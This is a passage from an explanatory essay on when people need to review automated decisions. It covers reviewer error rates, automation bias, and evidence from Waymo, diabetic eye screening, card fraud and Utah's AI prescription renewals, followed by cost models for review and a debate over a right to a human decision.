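Firms can also plant known errors to find out how many their reviewers catch. Suppose the shop hides 100 wrong refusals in a month's queue, and the clerks catch 60. They probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind. The manager must make sure that the software doesn't send the planted refusals to real customers. The test covers only the kinds of error that she thought of planting.

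Airports plant errors in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted as tests, and showing them their results soon afterwards, should reduce the risk of losing their trust.

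Rotation and breaks may reduce tiredness, but a manager should measure whether tiredness is causing missed errors before she reorganises shifts to prevent it. EU rules say that airport staff should not normally look at X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, and between versions of the same task with and without AI, but report no measured effects. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with about 1.2 million women in which the second reader went through the batch in reverse order, so that the two would not be tired at the same point. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the new order and 0.87% with the old one. These readers were trained specialists doing a full examination, and people who approve an agent's requests may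 tire more quickly.

The most encouraging evidence from real work comes from reviewers who had their own information and the power to disagree. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

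Holding people accountable can also help. In a later experiment with the simulated cockpit, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Employers often do the opposite, and Mitchell and colleagues advise them to drop targets that reward volume and avoid reviewers who benefit when the AI's work is approved. They also suggest monitoring whether reviewers spend less time per case while approving just as many. That could reveal careless review, but it is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it may leave a file open longer without reading it.

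### Which of the four causes a reviewer could catch

A reviewer can catch an error caused by missing facts if she has the facts or knows where to find them. The hotline staff had heard the caller, and a refund clerk may be able to open the courier's records. A firm can check this before hiring a reviewer by listing what she could look up that the software can't.

Bias is much harder to catch one case at a time. A clerk who reads a refusal letter to a customer with a foreign name sees one refusal with an acceptable reason. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions, so an analyst with all the records has a better chance of finding it than any number of clerks approving individual files. Reviewers may also share the bias or absorb it. The doctors who reviewed the health-care software's selections corrected very little of the bias, and people who chose job candidates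 with a biased AI often followed its preferences.

Whether reviewers catch errors caused by unfamiliar conditions depends largely on how those conditions arrive. People notice a single strange case fairly well, and a clerk who receives the shop's first claim for a sofa will probably see that a formula based on kettles doesn't apply. But she will miss a change in policy that nobody has told her about. If conditions change for everyone at once, cases may arrive faster than she can review them, as happened to Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco. Lost practice would also do the most damage in unfamiliar conditions, because reviewers then have to work out the answer themselves.

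Checking individual files doesn't settle who is responsible for a decision. Adding a reviewer helps only if she has the time to look into the decision and the power to change it. If a caseworker has 30 seconds to review a case and a fraud score she can't check, the people who set her workload and bought the software should answer for the result.

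## Where full automation works, and when review is worth its cost

A firm may do better without reviewers if they miss many errors and add some of their own. Driverless taxis, eye screening and card-fraud checks already run without anyone approving each decision, and there is good evidence on how well some of them perform.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

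Waymo calculated the figures itself from crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The data are public, so other researchers can repeat the work. The human rates come from police records, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The method passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

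The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates for the second comparison as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The results for single cities are rough because the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and counted only 64 for Waymo. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin.

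Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, answers part of this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. Nobody has published the data needed to compare Waymo with human taxi drivers, whom its cars are most likely to replace. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare deaths, since average American drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles.

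Infobae also reports that Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who criticised Waymo after the San Francisco power cut, thinks overall figures can hide unusual failures. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, and its cars have done worse on freeways. California banned them from its freeways on 11 November 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones even after Waymo tried to correct the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Nobody was hurt. In June, Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the same problem. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

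Waymo's cars all run similar software, so one fault can affect the whole fleet. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that two further recalls in November covered all 4,488 cars. An update can reach the whole fleet quickly, but it may not work. Waymo's cars had also driven past stopped school buses, and Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of these violations came after the company had finished installing its fix. Waymo says it has had no such citations since March 2026. Even so, Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

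### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Within minutes, the software refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another test in a year, or reports that the photographs aren't good enough.

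*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The software identified 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity), beating the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. The software's maker, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, but independent graders supplied the correct diagnoses, using more detailed images than the software had.

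If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would find about 87 of them and refer about 84 healthy people unnecessarily. The specialist would soon discover the unnecessary referrals. The 13 patients the software missed would go home for a year falsely reassured, and no one would know about the mistake.

Without the AI test, many patients get no test at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, offered 81 young people the AI test during a clinic visit and referred 83 others to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the test, but only 22% of the second group had an eye exam within six months. If the 100 adults with the disease went to a specialist at the same rate, even one who missed no cases would find only 22 of them.

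Buyers can't assume that another product will do as well. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven such systems on images from 23,724 US veterans. The systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, accepts liability for wrong diagnoses when clinics use the software as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. This gives the company a financial reason to find the cases its software misses. Its liability doesn't extend to a clinic's failure to act on a correct referral.

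### Card payments

When someone pays by card, software estimates the risk of fraud before the bank approves or declines the payment. Mastercard said in 2024 that its system helped banks score 143 billion payments a year, each in under 50 milliseconds. Having a person review each payment for ten seconds would require about 220,000 full-time staff and make shoppers wait.

Fraud-detection software often declines honest customers' payments. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, cite estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Better software can reduce the problem, as their model cut false alarms by 54% on 1.85 million payments at a large bank.

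Most of these errors are easy to correct. The bank sends a text message, the customer confirms that she made the payment, and she tries again. The bank also learns from her reply that its software was wrong, which it never learns when it wrongly refuses a loan. If the software lets a fraudulent payment through, US law limits a credit card holder's loss to $50, and the bank or the shop bears the rest.

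A declined card can strand a driver at a petrol station, and usually nobody compensates him. Freezing a whole account can also block someone's wages and rent payments, so a bank should treat it as a different kind of decision from declining a payment.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

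The system's task is narrow. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose. It covers 190 common medicines but no pain management drugs, ADHD drugs or injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and then the system would work alone. In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), although news reports often described the system as prescribing without human oversight.

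TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

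That is encouraging, but agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence than patients' health. The doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could miss a symptom it had not asked about. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash that may or may not come from the medicine. The 250 reviews are also too few to detect rare dangers. Even if doctors found no mistakes in them, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%.

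Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but the contract leaves the company's accountability for injuries unclear, according to Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello, cited by TechTarget. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that a second renewal trial, by August AI, has clearer liability terms and outside evaluators. Prescribers in that trial will at first check renewals before patients receive them, and in later phases will check them only afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

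### What the cases have in common

Five features might explain why automation works in these cases, though none of the cases clearly has all five.

| | Bounded task | Quick ground truth | Errors can be undone, or the system can stop safely | Monitoring of the whole system | Someone who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Mostly, on ordinary streets | Yes for crashes, less so for traffic violations | Injuries can't be undone, but a car can usually stop | Crash reports are compulsory, mileage reports voluntary | Waymo owns and runs the cars |
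| Eye screening | Yes | Only for patients it refers | Often, at the next test | Trial before launch, but missed cases are hard to trace | The maker, for the diagnosis |
| Card fraud | Yes | Minutes to weeks | Usually | Banks can track fraud losses and customers' replies | Bank or shop for fraud, usually nobody for false declines |
| Utah renewals | Yes | Doctors' opinions are quick, harm to patients may be slow | Not always | State data, plus outside evaluators in the newer trial | Insured, but the first contract is unclear |

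The clearest feature that successful fully automated systems share is a bounded task, but that isn't enough. Australia's Robodebt scheme also did one narrow calculation, but it lacked the other features. The agency did not check the debts against people's actual fortnightly earnings, and people who received false bills struggled to find anyone with the power to withdraw them.

Waymo's record suggests that a system can do well even when its errors can't be undone, if those errors are rare enough. Whether a system can stop safely also depends on how many others stop at the same time, as the San Francisco power cut showed. These are only four cases, chosen partly because they looked promising, so they can't prove that the features cause success. The features are more useful as a checklist before removing a reviewer.

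### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to have a person review every output. In money terms, review is worth its cost when:

cost of a review < error rate × detection rate × loss per error

If the software gets 1% of cases wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each error costs $500, reviewing a case is worth an average of 1% × 60% × $500 = $3. At $30 an hour, that pays for six minutes of a reviewer's time. If one in 1,000 card payments is a mistake that costs $100, reviewing a payment with the same detection rate is worth only six cents.

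The loss should include harm to customers as well as to the firm. A shop that wrongly keeps a customer's £40 may lose nothing itself, so if it counted only its own losses, it would have no reason to pay for a review.

The rule also holds only if reviewers never overturn a correct decision. Suppose they wrongly change 0.5% of the correct ones, at $500 per mistake. These mistakes cost about $2.48 per case, which leaves the review worth about 52 cents. If reviewers wrongly change 1%, review does more harm than good even if it is free. A firm therefore needs to measure both rates, especially since statistical formulas have often outperformed the professionals who might overrule them.

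### What the rule leaves out

Because the rule uses averages, it gives the same result for 1,000 unrelated errors in a year as for 1,000 errors from one faulty update. But when errors have a common cause, catching one can prevent the rest. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a faulty update causes 50 errors a day. If staff review 20 random decisions a day and catch 60% of the errors they see, they have about a 46% chance of catching at least one each day. On average, they would catch the first in about 2.2 days, after about 110 errors. If the firm waited a month for complaints, there would be 1,500. At $500 per error, the reviews would save about $700,000. They cost $3 each, or $60 a day.

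This benefit depends on someone investigating the first error and having the authority to stop the software. It strengthens the case for checking a small daily sample, which can reveal a common fault almost as well as checking everything, with a fraction of the work.

Irreversible errors make the loss much larger and harder to estimate. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million. If a doctor's three-minute review of a prescription renewal costs $10 and catches 60% of fatal mistakes, it is worth its cost when the software would make a fatal mistake more than about once in 780,000 renewals. A trial the size of Utah's is too small to show whether it does. Review isn't always safer, because a patient who waits for the doctor may run out of medicine, but checking a renewal afterwards may be too late to prevent a death.

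The average error rate can also hide a group that bears most of the errors. Suppose the 1% error rate is really 0.5% for 95% of customers and 10.5% for the other 5%. A review is then worth $1.50 for most customers and $31.50 for the smaller group. If each review costs $5, reviewing everyone doesn't pay, but reviewing the smaller group does. Fixing the software would still be better, since the firm's reviewers may share the bias and the group would have to wait longer for every decision. Counting losses in dollars may also understate the harm, because losing $500 hurts a poor family more than a rich one.

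### Four arrangements for the same task

Suppose a firm makes 100,000 decisions a year, with the same error rate, detection rate and loss as before, and pays $4 per review. It could review none of them, a random 5%, the 10% the software is least certain about, or all of them. Assume that the least certain 10% contains half the errors.

| Arrangement | Cost of reviews | Errors caught | Loss from errors that remain | Total cost |
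|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Random sample of 5% | $20,000 | 30 | $485,000 | $505,000 |
| Referral of the uncertain 10% | $40,000 | 300 | $350,000 | $390,000 |
| Review of everything | $400,000 | 600 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

Referral costs the least here. Reviewing everything catches twice as many errors as referral but costs the most. Referral would still be the cheapest, at $450,000, even if the uncertain cases took longer and cost $10 each to review.

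The result depends heavily on how well the software's confidence scores predict its errors. At $4 a review, referring the 10% of cases marked uncertain beats no review only if they contain more than about 13% of the errors. A supplier's claims about confidence scores are therefore worth testing on the firm's own cases. Referral also misses errors that come with high confidence scores, like the refunds refused because of courier delays.

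Random sampling looks slightly worse than no review because the table counts only the errors that sampling catches. Sampling also measures the error rate and can reveal new faults. The firm needs this information to check that the table's other figures are still right. For most tasks like this one, it would be sensible to refer the uncertain cases to a reviewer and sample the rest.

Reviewing every decision makes sense when reviews are cheap or errors are very costly. But a firm that already refers uncertain cases to people should calculate the benefit of reviewing the remaining cases separately. In this example, the remaining 90,000 decisions contain 500 errors, so each extra review is worth about $1.67 rather than $3. It may be worth even less, because people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

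### Decisions that may be owed to a person

Some people think this kind of calculation is out of place when a court sends someone to prison or an agency takes away a child. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to judgement themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant and knows what losing her freedom would mean, but software can't be in that position. On this view, a defendant loses something even if a machine gives him the same sentence a good judge would have.

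Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, replies in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that human decisions often lack the qualities people hope for. Officials may decide from a file without meeting the person, and may be unable to explain their reasoning. He suggests that a right to a well-designed and properly tested machine decision could protect people better.

Huq's reply is persuasive for a welfare office where a caseworker spends 30 seconds on each file, because the caseworker's approval gives the claimant neither a hearing nor a careful decision. It is weaker against Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose argument is about who may judge us rather than how well they judge. But following their principle can do serious harm. In the New York bail study, following the model could have kept many more people out of jail with no more missed court appearances. Someone jailed because a judge misread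 the risk might not think that having a human decide justified the detention.

An agency can respect much of the principle without having people make every decision. For example, software could approve benefit payments by itself, but only a person who had heard from the claimant could stop them. If the agency made 100,000 decisions a year and proposed to stop 5,000 payments, it would have to offer 5,000 hearings, in the cases where a mistake could leave someone unable to pay the rent.
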